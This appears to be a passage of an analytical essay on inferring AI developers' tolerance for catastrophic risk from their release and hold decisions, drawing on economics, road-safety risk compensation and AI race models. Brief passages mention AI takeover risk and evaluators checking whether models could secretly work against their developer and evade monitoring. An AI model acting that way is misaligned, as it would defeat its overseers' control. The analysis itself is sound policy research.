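The developer's intended audience also matters. Thezvi thought that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in the S-1, which it wrote for investors. Five weeks later, Amodei's essay for the general public presented a delay as a significant concession. An observer who knew only that Anthropic cared about appearances would not know whether it was more or less cautious than it appeared.

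The Tech Trenches critic argues that Anthropic's warnings are publicity because each one this year has come close to a product launch or a fundraising event, but admits to having no proof that anyone timed them. Amodei published his two essays on pacing AI development on 12 September 2026, ten days before Anthropic released a new model, and on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. The critic also lists the S-1 and another model release that autumn. About 77% of the days from September to November fell within eleven days of at least one of these four events, so two essays published on random dates would probably have looked just as suspicious.

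Good publicity can offset the cost of a pause. If pausing costs a developer $8 billion in sales but gains it $10 billion in goodwill, the developer would pause even if it saw no danger. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that developers need "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. A rule fixed in advance would at least make it harder for a company to pause only when doing so is good publicity.

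Regulators are also an audience. Shlegeris expects AI companies to impose a 10% or 20% annual risk of AI takeover, and he thinks regulators would find such levels insane. If a law required developers to keep the risk below some threshold, he would expect them to comply on paper with inaccurate risk assessments. The published figure for r would then reflect the legal limit rather than the developer's own estimate.

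## Estimating a range when the key quantities are unseen

An analyst who cannot observe r or q can set the lowest and highest plausible values for each, then work out the range of risk tolerances that would fit the developer's decisions.

### One release and one hold

Suppose a developer goes ahead only if the added risk, r − q, is no higher than its tolerance, T, which is fixed. It releases one model and later holds another back. The analyst thinks r was between 0.1% and 10% for the first model and between 0.5% and 20% for the second. In both cases q could be anything from zero to 0.9r, so the developer's action could account for anywhere from a tenth of the risk to all of it.

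The release shows that T is at least as large as the risk it added. That risk was smallest, at 0.01%, if r was 0.1% and q was 0.09%. It may have been far larger, but the analyst can conclude only that T is at least 0.01%. The hold shows that T is below the risk the second model would have added. That risk was largest, at 20%, if r was 20% and q was zero, so T is below 20%.

These two decisions are consistent with a developer that would refuse any chance of catastrophe above 1 in 10,000, and also with one that would accept almost 1 in 5. The analyst might then learn that r was exactly 1% for the release and 2% for the hold, that q was zero both times, or both.

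| What the analyst knows | T is at least | T is below | Upper bound ÷ lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ranges for r and q | 0.01% | 20% | 2,000 |
| q = 0 | 0.1% | 20% | 200 |
| r = 1% and r = 2% | 0.1% | 2% | 20 |
| Both | 1% | 2% | 2 |

The developer's decisions are the same in every row, so only the extra facts about r and q narrowed the range. Learning r narrowed it a hundredfold, and learning q narrowed it tenfold. Which fact narrows the range more depends on the starting ranges. If q could be as high as 0.999r, because the developer might have been almost certain that a rival would cause the same catastrophe, learning q would narrow the range a thousandfold.

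Watching more releases does not help by itself. After a hundred more with the same ranges for r and q, the lower bound would still be 0.01%. Test scores help only a little if they show how dangerous two models are relative to each other but not how dangerous either is. Even if the analyst knew that q was zero and that the second model was exactly twice as dangerous as the first, T could be anywhere from 0.25% to 20%.

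The upper bound is valid only if the developer follows a cap. Under the benefit rule, a hold shows that the added risk was too large for that model's benefit, but it sets no limit on the risk the developer would accept for a more valuable model. For example, the developer might refuse half a point of added risk when b is 0.1% but accept five points when b is 6%. Even a developer with a cap may hold back a safe model because it expects poor sales, so the analyst must also assume that the cap was the reason for the hold.

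### Estimating preferences without assuming what people knew

Economists who study insurance purchases or voting face a similar problem, because they don't know exactly what each person knew at the time. Many studies make an assumption about that knowledge, such as that everyone was fully informed. Gualdani and Sinha (2020), in *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, drop such assumptions. In their model, each person starts with a general belief, called a prior, learns anything from nothing to the whole truth, updates the belief correctly and picks the option that looks best.

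Their method tests one candidate set of preferences after another. It keeps a candidate if some pattern of knowledge would have led people with those preferences to make the choices in the data. To avoid searching through every possible pattern, Gualdani and Sinha imagine an adviser who knows the truth and recommends an option to each person. According to a theorem by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, a suitable pattern of knowledge exists whenever the adviser could meet these conditions, and only then:

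- The adviser's recommendations are consistent with the prior.
- Nobody who hears a recommendation would expect to do better by ignoring it.
- The adviser recommends each option as often as people chose it.

A computer can check all of this with linear programming, a standard technique for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities.

Gualdani and Sinha tested the method on a simulated insurance market in which they set the customers' preferences. A third of the customers knew whether they would have an accident, a third knew some of the causes, and a third knew only the general odds. Two parameters described how the customers' dislike of risk varied, and another described how strongly a personal characteristic affected their chance of an accident.

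| Parameter | True value | Estimate if the analyst assumes nobody had private knowledge | Range without that assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the characteristic on accidents | 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.2 to 1.1 |
| First parameter for dislike of risk | 1 | 0.78 | 0 upwards, with no limit |
| Second parameter for dislike of risk | 10 | 2.41 | 0 upwards, with no limit |

The usual assumption gave a precise but wrong answer, especially for the second parameter. Without it, the choices gave some information about accidents but almost none about attitudes to risk, which correspond to a developer's risk tolerance. The range for the second parameter stayed unlimited even in a version where nobody actually had private knowledge.

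The estimated range also widens when the people choosing are less informed. In another simulation, people chose between products, and the true effect of one product characteristic on their choices was 1.6. When half of them were fully informed, the method put the effect between 0.5 and 2.7. When only a tenth were, it could show only that the effect was above 0.4. AI developers know little about the probability of catastrophe. The method also assumes data on a large number of people, and there are only a handful of AI developers.

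*Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2025) uses even less data, only how often someone chose each option. Given that person's preferences, its method finds every prior that could have produced those frequencies. In one example, an analyst can count a judge's bail decisions but doesn't know which defendants would have reoffended.

The same reasoning applies to a hypothetical developer that accepts an r of up to 5% and holds back one model in five. It must have thought that r was at least 5% for each model it held back. Even if it thought r was zero for the others, its average estimate was at least 0.2 × 5% = 1%. Its average estimate was at most 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%, which it would reach if it thought r was 5% for every released model and every held model was certain to cause a catastrophe.

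The calculation also works in reverse. If an analyst knew that the developer's average estimate was 0.5%, its cap could be at most 0.5% ÷ 0.2 = 2.5%, because holding back a fifth of its models under a higher cap would push the average above 0.5%. But this requires a full count of the models the developer held back, and it must have held back each one for fear of catastrophe.

Doval and colleagues do not try to infer beliefs and preferences together, because without further restrictions some combination of the two fits any behaviour. For example, a developer whose estimate of r always equalled its cap would be indifferent between releasing and holding, so any record of its decisions would fit. This is a simple case of the general proof that one cannot infer what an agent wants from its behaviour alone.

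### Calculating the answer for every possible cost

Another approach is to try a range of values for an unseen quantity and report how the answer changes. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) do this for a developer that gives software defenders a new model before attackers can use it. The developer's payoff is the defenders' welfare minus a cost for each week that it keeps the model from the public. They could not base this cost on public data, so they tried values from zero to 0.5, where 1 is the damage one attack does in a week if nobody has installed the fix.

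As the delay cost rose, the best head start for defenders shortened in steps. For the move from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its more capable Mythos Preview, at a delay cost of 0.05, the best head start was 12 weeks if attackers and defenders were racing over one software flaw and 24 weeks if they were racing over two. The best type of release was less sensitive to the assumptions than the length of the head start. The researchers estimated the models' hacking and patching skills by asking a panel of AI models playing security experts. When they varied those skills, some head start was best in 80% to 95% of the simulations for each new model.

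An outsider could observe the length of a real head start and use such a model to work out which delay costs would make it the best choice. But the outsider would learn only the cost of delay relative to the developer's concern for defenders. A developer that loses twice as much from each week of delay and cares twice as much about defenders would choose the same head start. Landolt and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by fixing the weight on defenders' welfare at one.

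### Asking people for their probabilities

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that economists should collect data on people's beliefs instead of assuming them. He illustrates the problem with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people value fairness.

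Manski considers six types of proposer, combining two attitudes (selfish and fair-minded) with three beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six offer an even split, and two of those four are selfish. One of the selfish types believes that the chance of acceptance equals the share offered. With $10 to divide, an offer of $5 gives this player a 50% chance of keeping $5, worth $2.50 on average. An offer of $4 gives a 40% chance of keeping $6, worth $2.40 on average.

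When economists can't observe people's beliefs, they often assume that people know the true probabilities. Manski finds this implausible because people face the same difficulties in learning those probabilities as economists, who often disagree about them. Since the early 1990s, surveys have instead asked people to estimate their chances of losing a job, becoming a victim of crime or earning a given income. Where someone has no precise probability in mind, Manski suggests asking for a range. In a later paper, he discusses research that questions whether people have well-defined probabilities at all and report them accurately.

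Even ranges for r and q would narrow the estimate in the worked example. Suppose the developer's own records put r between 0.8% and 1.5% for the release and between 2% and 4% for the hold, with q no more than half of r in both cases. Its tolerance would then be between 0.4% and 4%, a tenfold range instead of a 2,000-fold one.

### Forecasts, surveys and rules set in advance

Dated internal forecasts are the most direct substitute for the missing r. They could also supply part of q, if staff forecast when rivals will match each model. Outsiders could score the forecasts of events smaller than a catastrophe. Suppose a company gives a 5% chance, for each of 20 models, that someone will bypass the model's safeguards within a month of release, and this happens to eight of them. The company's Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not),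 is 0.36. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 40% each time would have scored 0.24.

A company could write many forecasts and disclose only the successful ones, or forecast trivial events. Either would be harder if it had to give every forecast to an outsider before the outcome was known. It could still submit one set of numbers for scoring and use another to make decisions. For catastrophes, near-term scores would not reveal this, because forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get almost identical scores if no catastrophe happens.

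Developers' current publications fall well short of this. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers AI systems automating research. Anthropic described the risk only as "very low", so an analyst has no number from which to calculate a bound.

An anonymous staff survey would show how much estimates of r and q differ inside a company, and whether the people closest to a model think it is more dangerous than the leaders do. But the company could influence the results by choosing whom to ask or discouraging frank answers. Employees might also exaggerate the danger to win a pause, or play it down to protect the value of their shares, and the most worried people may already have left.

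Fear of identification is a practical obstacle. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account.

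Survey researchers can protect respondents by adding chance to the answers. Each employee secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so a single "yes" doesn't reveal what that employee thinks. If 60% say yes to "Do you think this release adds more than a 1% chance of catastrophe?", about 20% of the staff believe it, because half the answers were automatic and 50% + 50% × 20% = 60%. Surveys of technical staff are feasible. METR surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers between February and April 2026, though it asked how they used AI tools at work.

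If a developer publishes a decision rule before the evidence arrives, it states its tolerance directly, and outsiders can check whether it follows the rule. For example, it could promise in January to hold back any model whose monitoring misses more than 2% of planted attacks. Because this rule limits only missed attacks, an analyst would still need to estimate how the miss rate relates to the risk of catastrophe.

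The developer could set the limit at a level it expects to pass, rewrite the rule after a bad result, or repeat the test. If a model has a 30% chance of passing each time, three attempts give it a 66% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.7³). A rule is therefore more informative if an outsider runs the test and the developer cannot change the rule at short notice. The nearest existing rules are the capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks. Landolt and colleagues point out that these thresholds cover whether to deploy a model but not when.

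### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators with employee-level access could supply more of the missing information than any of these. They could read the estimates of r that a company used, its assessments of rivals and the reasons it gave at the time. They could also count the models and training runs it abandoned. As with the federal agencies' cancer estimates, inferring a tolerance requires the figure the company used, even if the evaluators can produce a better one.

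Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often have limited model access, information and time, which makes their findings less reliable. Access has since improved, especially at Anthropic. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot risk report there using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and broad access to internal systems by 15 October 2026. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need approval to publish.

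OpenAI announced its own programme with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Altman had promised employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. For instance, OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to and may withhold information on grounds of security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was pleased with the choice of evaluators but agreed that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

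A company can shape what evaluators learn without falsifying anything, by showing them its best-documented decisions or giving them more material than they have time to read. Mother Jones reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's.

Companies can also influence evaluators by choosing and paying them. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic funds the work of one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

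Voluntary participation creates another bias. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but any of them could have withdrawn before publication for any reason. They could also redact non-public information about themselves, and METR did not always tell readers when they had. If a company with an embarrassing record is more likely to withdraw or redact, a risk tolerance estimated from what remains will be too low.

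The evaluators' current assignments are also more about models than decisions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the OpenAI projects examine whether models could secretly work against the company, whether its monitoring would catch them, and what its alignment tests miss. These findings help assess how dangerous the models are, but to bound OpenAI's risk tolerance, the evaluators would also need the risk estimates behind its past releases and a list of the models it held back.

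## Why a constant level of risk does not prove a risk target

A developer's risk of catastrophe could stay level for years, while its models grew more capable and its safeguards improved, even if the developer had no risk target. A developer that follows a trade-off rule can produce the same record, and so can several firms that are each trying to beat the others. Outsiders therefore could not infer a target from a level record, even if they could measure the risk exactly. Road safety researchers have argued over a similar question since the 1970s.

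### Drivers in safer cars

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required cars to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and other safety features (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). According to Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman found that extra deaths among people outside the cars offset the lives saved inside them.

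Peltzman (1975) argued that new car safety features made accidents less harmful to drivers, who responded by taking more risks. Economists call this risk compensation.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde argued in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982) that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk that the population aims for. On this theory, if a safety measure doesn't change that target, drivers adjust until the accident rate returns to where it was.

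A constant death rate after the arrival of seat belts would fit both Peltzman's account and Wilde's. In Peltzman's account, drivers take more risks because seat belts make crashes less harmful, and this response happens to cancel the benefit, though it could have been smaller or larger. In Wilde's account, the response must cancel the benefit because drivers have a target level of risk.

Later studies mostly found a smaller response than Peltzman had. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no riskier driving. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* notes that most tests had found some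 offsetting behaviour but used aggregate data, which cannot show how individual drivers reacted.

The response seems to be larger in motor racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, because drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. These drivers need not have been aiming for a certain number of casualties. They wanted to win, and a safer car let them drive faster at the same risk.

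In *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, Adams called Wilde's theory "plausible but untestable", because nobody can measure target levels of risk and no index covers all the losses from accidents. In *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety*, Wilde presented evidence that traffic deaths per head rose and fell with the economy in seven countries, and interpreted this as a change in the risk that people accept for the benefits of driving. If a constant death rate counts as evidence of a constant target and a changing rate as evidence of a changing target, no death rate can contradict the theory.

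L. Evans concluded that accident data had refuted the theory, but Wilde (1986) disputed this in *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data*. Evans and Adams could both be right, but only about different versions of the theory. Data can refute a version in which the target stays fixed, but not one in which it may change whenever the accident rate does.

Wilde's evidence for a risk target includes countries that switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. In Wilde, Robertson and Pless, *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, he argues that drivers at first overestimated the danger and took more care, so accidents fell until they learned that the roads were safer than they had thought. This suggests that people respond to the risk they perceive. But a driver with no target, who weighs danger against speed, would also slow down when the roads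 seemed more dangerous.

An analyst of AI developers could make the same mistake by attributing every rise in a developer's risk to a new target. The claim that a developer has a risk target is testable only if the analyst specifies in advance what would change the target.

### One developer choosing how far to go

The economist Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, gives a simple model of an AI developer with no risk target. Other people do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe, which he calls survival, is

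P = e^(−C/S).

In the notation for go and hold decisions, r is 1 − P. The model sets q to zero, because a developer that chooses C = 0 survives for certain.

The developer counts a catastrophe as worth zero. If it survives, it gets C + k, where k is the value it puts on a world without the system. Trammell measures capability by its benefit to the developer, so one more unit of C is always worth one more unit of value. The developer therefore chooses C to maximise

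P(C + k) = e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

Raising C by a small amount brings a gain of e^(−C/S) per unit, because the developer enjoys the extra benefit only if it survives. It also lowers the probability of survival by e^(−C/S) ÷ S per unit, which puts the whole of C + k at risk. The best choice is where the gain equals the loss:

1 = (C + k) ÷ S, so C = S − k.

If k is larger than S, the developer chooses C = 0. Otherwise, survival is P = e^(−1 + k/S).

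The table compares three developers that follow this rule with one that has a risk target and one that has a capability target, when safety work doubles from 2 to 4.

| Developer | C when S = 2 | C when S = 4 | P when S = 2 | P when S = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises P(C + k), with k = 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Maximises P(C + k), with k = 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Maximises P(C + k), with k = −1 | 3 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
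| Risk target of P = 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Capability target of C = 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.47 |

The developer with k = 0 regards a world without its system as no better than a catastrophe. When safety work doubles, this developer doubles C, and its risk stays at 63%. The developer with a risk target also doubles C and keeps its risk constant. The difference in their levels of risk doesn't help an outsider tell which one has a target, because a developer with a risk target of P = 0.37 would make exactly the same choices as the one with k = 0 at every level of S.

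The 63% risk comes from the formula and is not an estimate. But real developers can also hold risk constant by weighing it against benefit, even if they have no rule to keep it constant.

Trammell explains this result by treating safety work as a cut in the price of capability. A shopper who likes to split $10 a week equally between carrots and potatoes, each costing $1, buys five of each. If the price of carrots falls to 50 cents, she buys ten carrots and still buys five potatoes. She would buy only two or three potatoes if their price doubled, but someone who looked only at her potato purchases before then might mistakenly conclude that she aims for five a week.

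With k = 1, the developer values the world as it is, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe. It takes less risk than the developer with k = 0, but it takes more risk as safety improves. If S were only 1, it would build nothing and the risk would be zero. Trammell compares this with aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

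At S = 4, the developer with k = 1 and the developer with a capability target both choose C = 3 and have the same risk. An outsider would need to see their choices for at least one other level of safety work to tell them apart.

### Changes that separate an optimiser from a target

A change in k would distinguish a developer that maximises P(C + k) with k = 0 from one with a risk target of P = 0.37. Suppose S is 4 and each developer's existing products become so valuable that k rises from 0 to 1. The first developer now has more to lose, so it cuts C from 4 to 3, and its risk falls from 63% to 53%. The developer with a risk target stays at C = 4.

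A rise in the value of AI would not have the same effect. If each unit of capability became worth twice as much, a developer with k = 0 would maximise 2PC instead of PC, which is highest at the same C. A developer with k = 1 would choose a higher C, as if k had halved. So if a developer's risk stays the same after a jump in revenue, that does not prove it has a risk target.

With e^(−C/S), each extra unit of capability cuts the probability of survival by the same proportion. Trammell also considers P = 1 − C²/S, where the first units of capability are almost harmless and later ones are much more dangerous. A developer with k = 0 then maximises C − C³/S by choosing C so that 3C² = S. The probability of survival is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, whatever the amount of safety work.

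This developer still holds risk constant as safety improves, but at 33% instead of 63%. A developer with a target of P = 0.37 would keep its risk at 63% on either curve. On the new curve with S = 4, the developer with the target would choose a C of about 1.6, and the developer without one would choose about 1.2.

Outsiders can rarely observe k or the shape of the curve, so they would also have to rely on other changes, such as news about the danger itself.

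### A developer already going as fast as it can

So far, only the developer's fear of a catastrophe has limited C. Real developers also face limits on chips, staff, money and ideas. Trammell models these limits by giving C a ceiling. The developer then chooses S − k or the ceiling, whichever is lower.

For a developer with k = 0 and a ceiling of 3, the results are:

| Safety work | C | Survival | Survival if there were no ceiling |
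|---|---|---|---|
| S = 2 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| S = 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| S = 8 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

Between S = 4 and S = 8, the developer does not respond to safety work, and its risk falls from 53% to 31%. It behaves the same as a developer with a capability target of 3, but it would have accepted a risk of 63% if it could have built something more capable. The risk it takes therefore sets only a lower limit on its tolerance. An observer would learn more if safeguards got worse, because if S fell back to 2, the developer without a target would cut C to 2, while the developer with a capability target would stay at 3.

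On some risk curves, only the ceiling stops the developer. Trammell mentions P = S ÷ (C + S), where the danger rises more slowly at high capability. With k = 0, the developer's expected benefit is SC ÷ (C + S), which keeps rising with C, so the developer goes as fast as it can however little safety work there is.

Trammell finds the sudden switch at the ceiling implausible, because making aeroplanes 1% safer would probably make pilots more careless, but by less than 1%. He expects risk compensation to weaken gradually as people approach the most they could gain from ignoring danger. Airlines are close to this point, since flying recklessly would save passengers only a few minutes and a little money. Racing drivers still have much to gain from taking risks, which helps explain why safer cars did not reduce Formula One casualties.

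One reader of Trammell's post objected that AI developers were not holding back much for the sake of safety, and perhaps never would. If they carry on at full speed whatever the danger, safety work cannot speed them up, so it simply reduces the risk. Trammell replied that he did not know whether risk compensation was large for AI, and agreed that developers were showing little restraint in 2024. He thought this had a good chance of changing if they became able to build systems with enormous benefits and large risks, because they would then have more reason to hold back.

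The delays by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 are some evidence that this change has begun, if fear of catastrophe caused them. If the reader's objection still applies to a developer, we can learn little about its risk tolerance from its failure to speed up when safety improves, because it could not have gone faster.

Developers need time to notice that safeguards have improved and to build something more capable in response, so risk may fall for months before it rises again. During those months, a developer with a risk target would look like one with a capability target.

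### When the developer misjudges the risk

In Trammell's basic model, the developer knows how dangerous its system is. He also considers a developer that believes there has been twice as much safety work as there really has. With k = 0, it chooses C = 2S and expects to survive with a probability of 0.37. Its real chance is e^(−2), or 0.14, so its risk stays at 86% however much safety work there is. The developer never chose that level and would reject it if it knew.

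Misjudging how quickly safety work reduces risk has a different effect. The next table compares developers that maximise P(C + k) with k = 0 to one with a risk target, when the true survival curve is e^(−C/S).

| Developer's rule | Survival curve it believes in | Survival it expects | True survival at S = 2 | True survival at S = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | e^(−C/S), which is correct | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
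| k = 0 | e^(−C/S²), which overrates new safety work | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| k = 0 | e^(−C/√S), which underrates new safety work | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Risk target of P = 0.9 | e^(−C/S²), which overrates new safety work | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The developer in the last row has a risk target and follows it faithfully, but its true risk rises from 19% to 34%. An outsider who measured the risk correctly would conclude that the developer had no target. Constant risk therefore doesn't prove that a developer has a risk target, and a developer that has one may still not keep its risk constant.

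These mistakes are easy to make because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, as Gan (2026) observes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The paper models a developer bound by two promises: a ceiling on the monthly risk of losing control of AI, which is like a risk target, and a deadline for reaching each level of capability, which is like a capability target.

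In Gan's scenario, which relies on judgements by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the final model would carry about 57 times the risk the ceiling allows if there were no new safety knowledge. A developer that put all its computing power into safety research would need at least 17.2 months to close the gap, and the deadline allows 30. The developer can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes.

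If safety research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, and the developer would have to break one promise or the other. The developer's choice would show which promise mattered more to it. As long as safety research is productive enough to keep both promises, the developer's record may not show which it would break.

Better information can also reduce risk without making the technology itself safer. If a developer overestimates its safeguards, tests that reveal their weaknesses should make it slow down. The reader who questioned Trammell's model added that a shared view of the danger would reduce the chance that the most optimistic developer presses ahead alone.

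### Several firms trying to win

When firms compete, safety improvements give each one another reason to take risks. Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and three colleagues described this in a 2022 working paper, and the research group Modeling Cooperation worked with Trager to build an interactive version of their safety-performance trade-off model. The model uses a curve showing the highest performance a firm can achieve at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so a firm could keep the same performance and be safer, or accept its old level of risk, or a higher one, to gain a lead over its rivals.

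In this model, competition can cancel the whole benefit of the breakthrough. But safety improvements always reduce risk if firms are already close to a performance boundary, where further performance gains are prohibitively expensive. Small safety improvements may therefore help most when firms care little about safety, because these firms have already pushed performance as far as they can. A breakthrough can increase total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely in practice.

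Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, set out equations for a similar race. Each firm buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. If it spends X on performance and Y on safety, then

performance = B × X^β

odds of avoiding a disaster = A × Y^α ÷ performance^θ.

A and B measure how productive the spending is, α and β measure how quickly its returns diminish, and θ measures how much harder it is to make better systems safe. Odds of 1 mean a 50% chance of avoiding disaster.

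Suppose a firm with A = B = 1, α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1 always divides its computing power equally. With 4 units for each purpose, its performance is 2 and its odds are 2 ÷ 2 = 1. With 16 units for each, its performance is 4 and its odds are 4 ÷ 4 = 1. Its risk stays at 50% as its performance doubles, merely because it follows a budgeting habit. If θ were 1.5, the same habit would raise the risk from 59% to 67%.

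Jensen and colleagues then add the contest, in which a firm's chance of winning a prize is its share of the firms' total performance. If any firm causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each firm suffers a loss, d. Jensen and colleagues solve the full model by computer, but a simplified version that combines their contest with Trammell's survival curve can be solved by hand.

Let two identical firms choose capabilities C₁ and C₂. Both survive with probability P = e^(−(C₁ + C₂)/S). If the prize is worth 1 and computing power is free, the first firm's expected payoff is

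P × share − (1 − P) × d = P × (share + d) − d.

The firm therefore maximises P(share + d), which has the same form as Trammell's P(C + k). When both firms choose the same C, a small increase by one of them raises its share by 1 ÷ (4C) per unit, and the extra danger costs it (½ + d) ÷ S. Setting these equal gives

C = S ÷ (2 + 4d), and P = e^(−1/(1 + 2d)).

The second formula does not contain S, so the amount of safety work does not affect the probability of survival. If a disaster costs each firm half the value of the prize, that probability is 0.61. When safety work doubles, both firms double their capability, and neither gains an advantage over the other. As safety improved, a single developer with a positive k took more risk, but these two firms hold risk constant, whatever the value of d. They would accept less risk if d were larger, and more if another competitor joined. With three firms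 and the same d, the probability of survival falls to 0.45.

Both firms would be better off if neither built anything, because the prize is the same size whatever they build and each would still have an even chance of winning it. Their 39% risk therefore comes from the contest and would be a poor measure of the risk either would choose without a rival.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how large this effect could be with three competing labs. Each lab puts half its computing power into making AI more capable. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the labs followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

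At the speed the labs choose, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk, by 0.083. If they cared only about earning money sooner and ignored the risk they impose on each other, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.0075. An observer who left out the contest between labs would therefore overestimate their willingness to accept risk by a factor of about eleven. This factor depends on Gan's assumption that labs devote half their computing power to capability research, because he set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The 18 months and the 75% are again judgements by AI Futures Project.

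A developer's position in the race also affects how much risk it takes. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a firm with cheap enough computing power can get so far ahead that it can win while being very safe. If a developer takes less risk after gaining a large lead, it may be because of the lead rather than a new concern for safety.

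In the same model, Jensen and colleagues call firms "safety-conscious" if they believe safety is expensive to achieve. A firm may therefore spend more on safety without fearing disaster more.

Competition can also produce a record that closely resembles the one a risk target would produce. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-maximising firms and a safety threshold that rises steadily over time. There is no risk while neither firm's capability is above the threshold. If either firm's capability is above it, both firms face a danger of disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm can race, pause or choose any speed in between.

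Suppose that each firm's profits grow by 20% a year if both race, and that the threshold rises at 40% of racing speed. If the firms keep exactly to the threshold, their profits grow by 8% a year. Both are better off keeping to it if racing from the threshold would carry a yearly risk equivalent to at least 12%, the growth they give up. If safety improved twice as fast, profits would grow by 16% a year at the threshold, and a yearly risk equivalent to 4% would be enough.

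Two firms that care only about profit can behave as if they had a risk target. If both keep to the threshold, their risk stays at zero and they go faster when safety improves faster. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is stable when the danger above the threshold is low, and that keeping to the threshold is stable when the danger is high. In between, both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other.

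## Patterns of decisions that would tell the explanations apart

An outsider can tell the explanations of a developer's conduct apart only by seeing how that conduct changes when something else does, such as the developer's own estimate of the risk, a rival's progress or the money at stake.

### What each rule predicts

The table shows how a developer following each rule would change its speed, meaning how soon it trains or releases a more capable model. It assumes the developer is already at the limit its rule sets and could go faster or slower. Under either cap, the developer takes as much risk as the cap allows, so the cap works as a risk target.

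| Rule | Safety methods improve | The developer's estimate of r jumps | A rival advances | The commercial prize grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on total risk (r) | Faster | Slower | No faster, perhaps slower | No change |
| Cap on added risk (r − q) | Faster | Slower | Faster | No change |
| Absolute capability target | No change, so risk falls | No change, so risk rises | No change | No change |
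| Capability target relative to rivals | No change, so risk falls | No change, so risk rises | Faster | No change |
| Trade-off rule | Faster | Slower | Usually faster | Faster |
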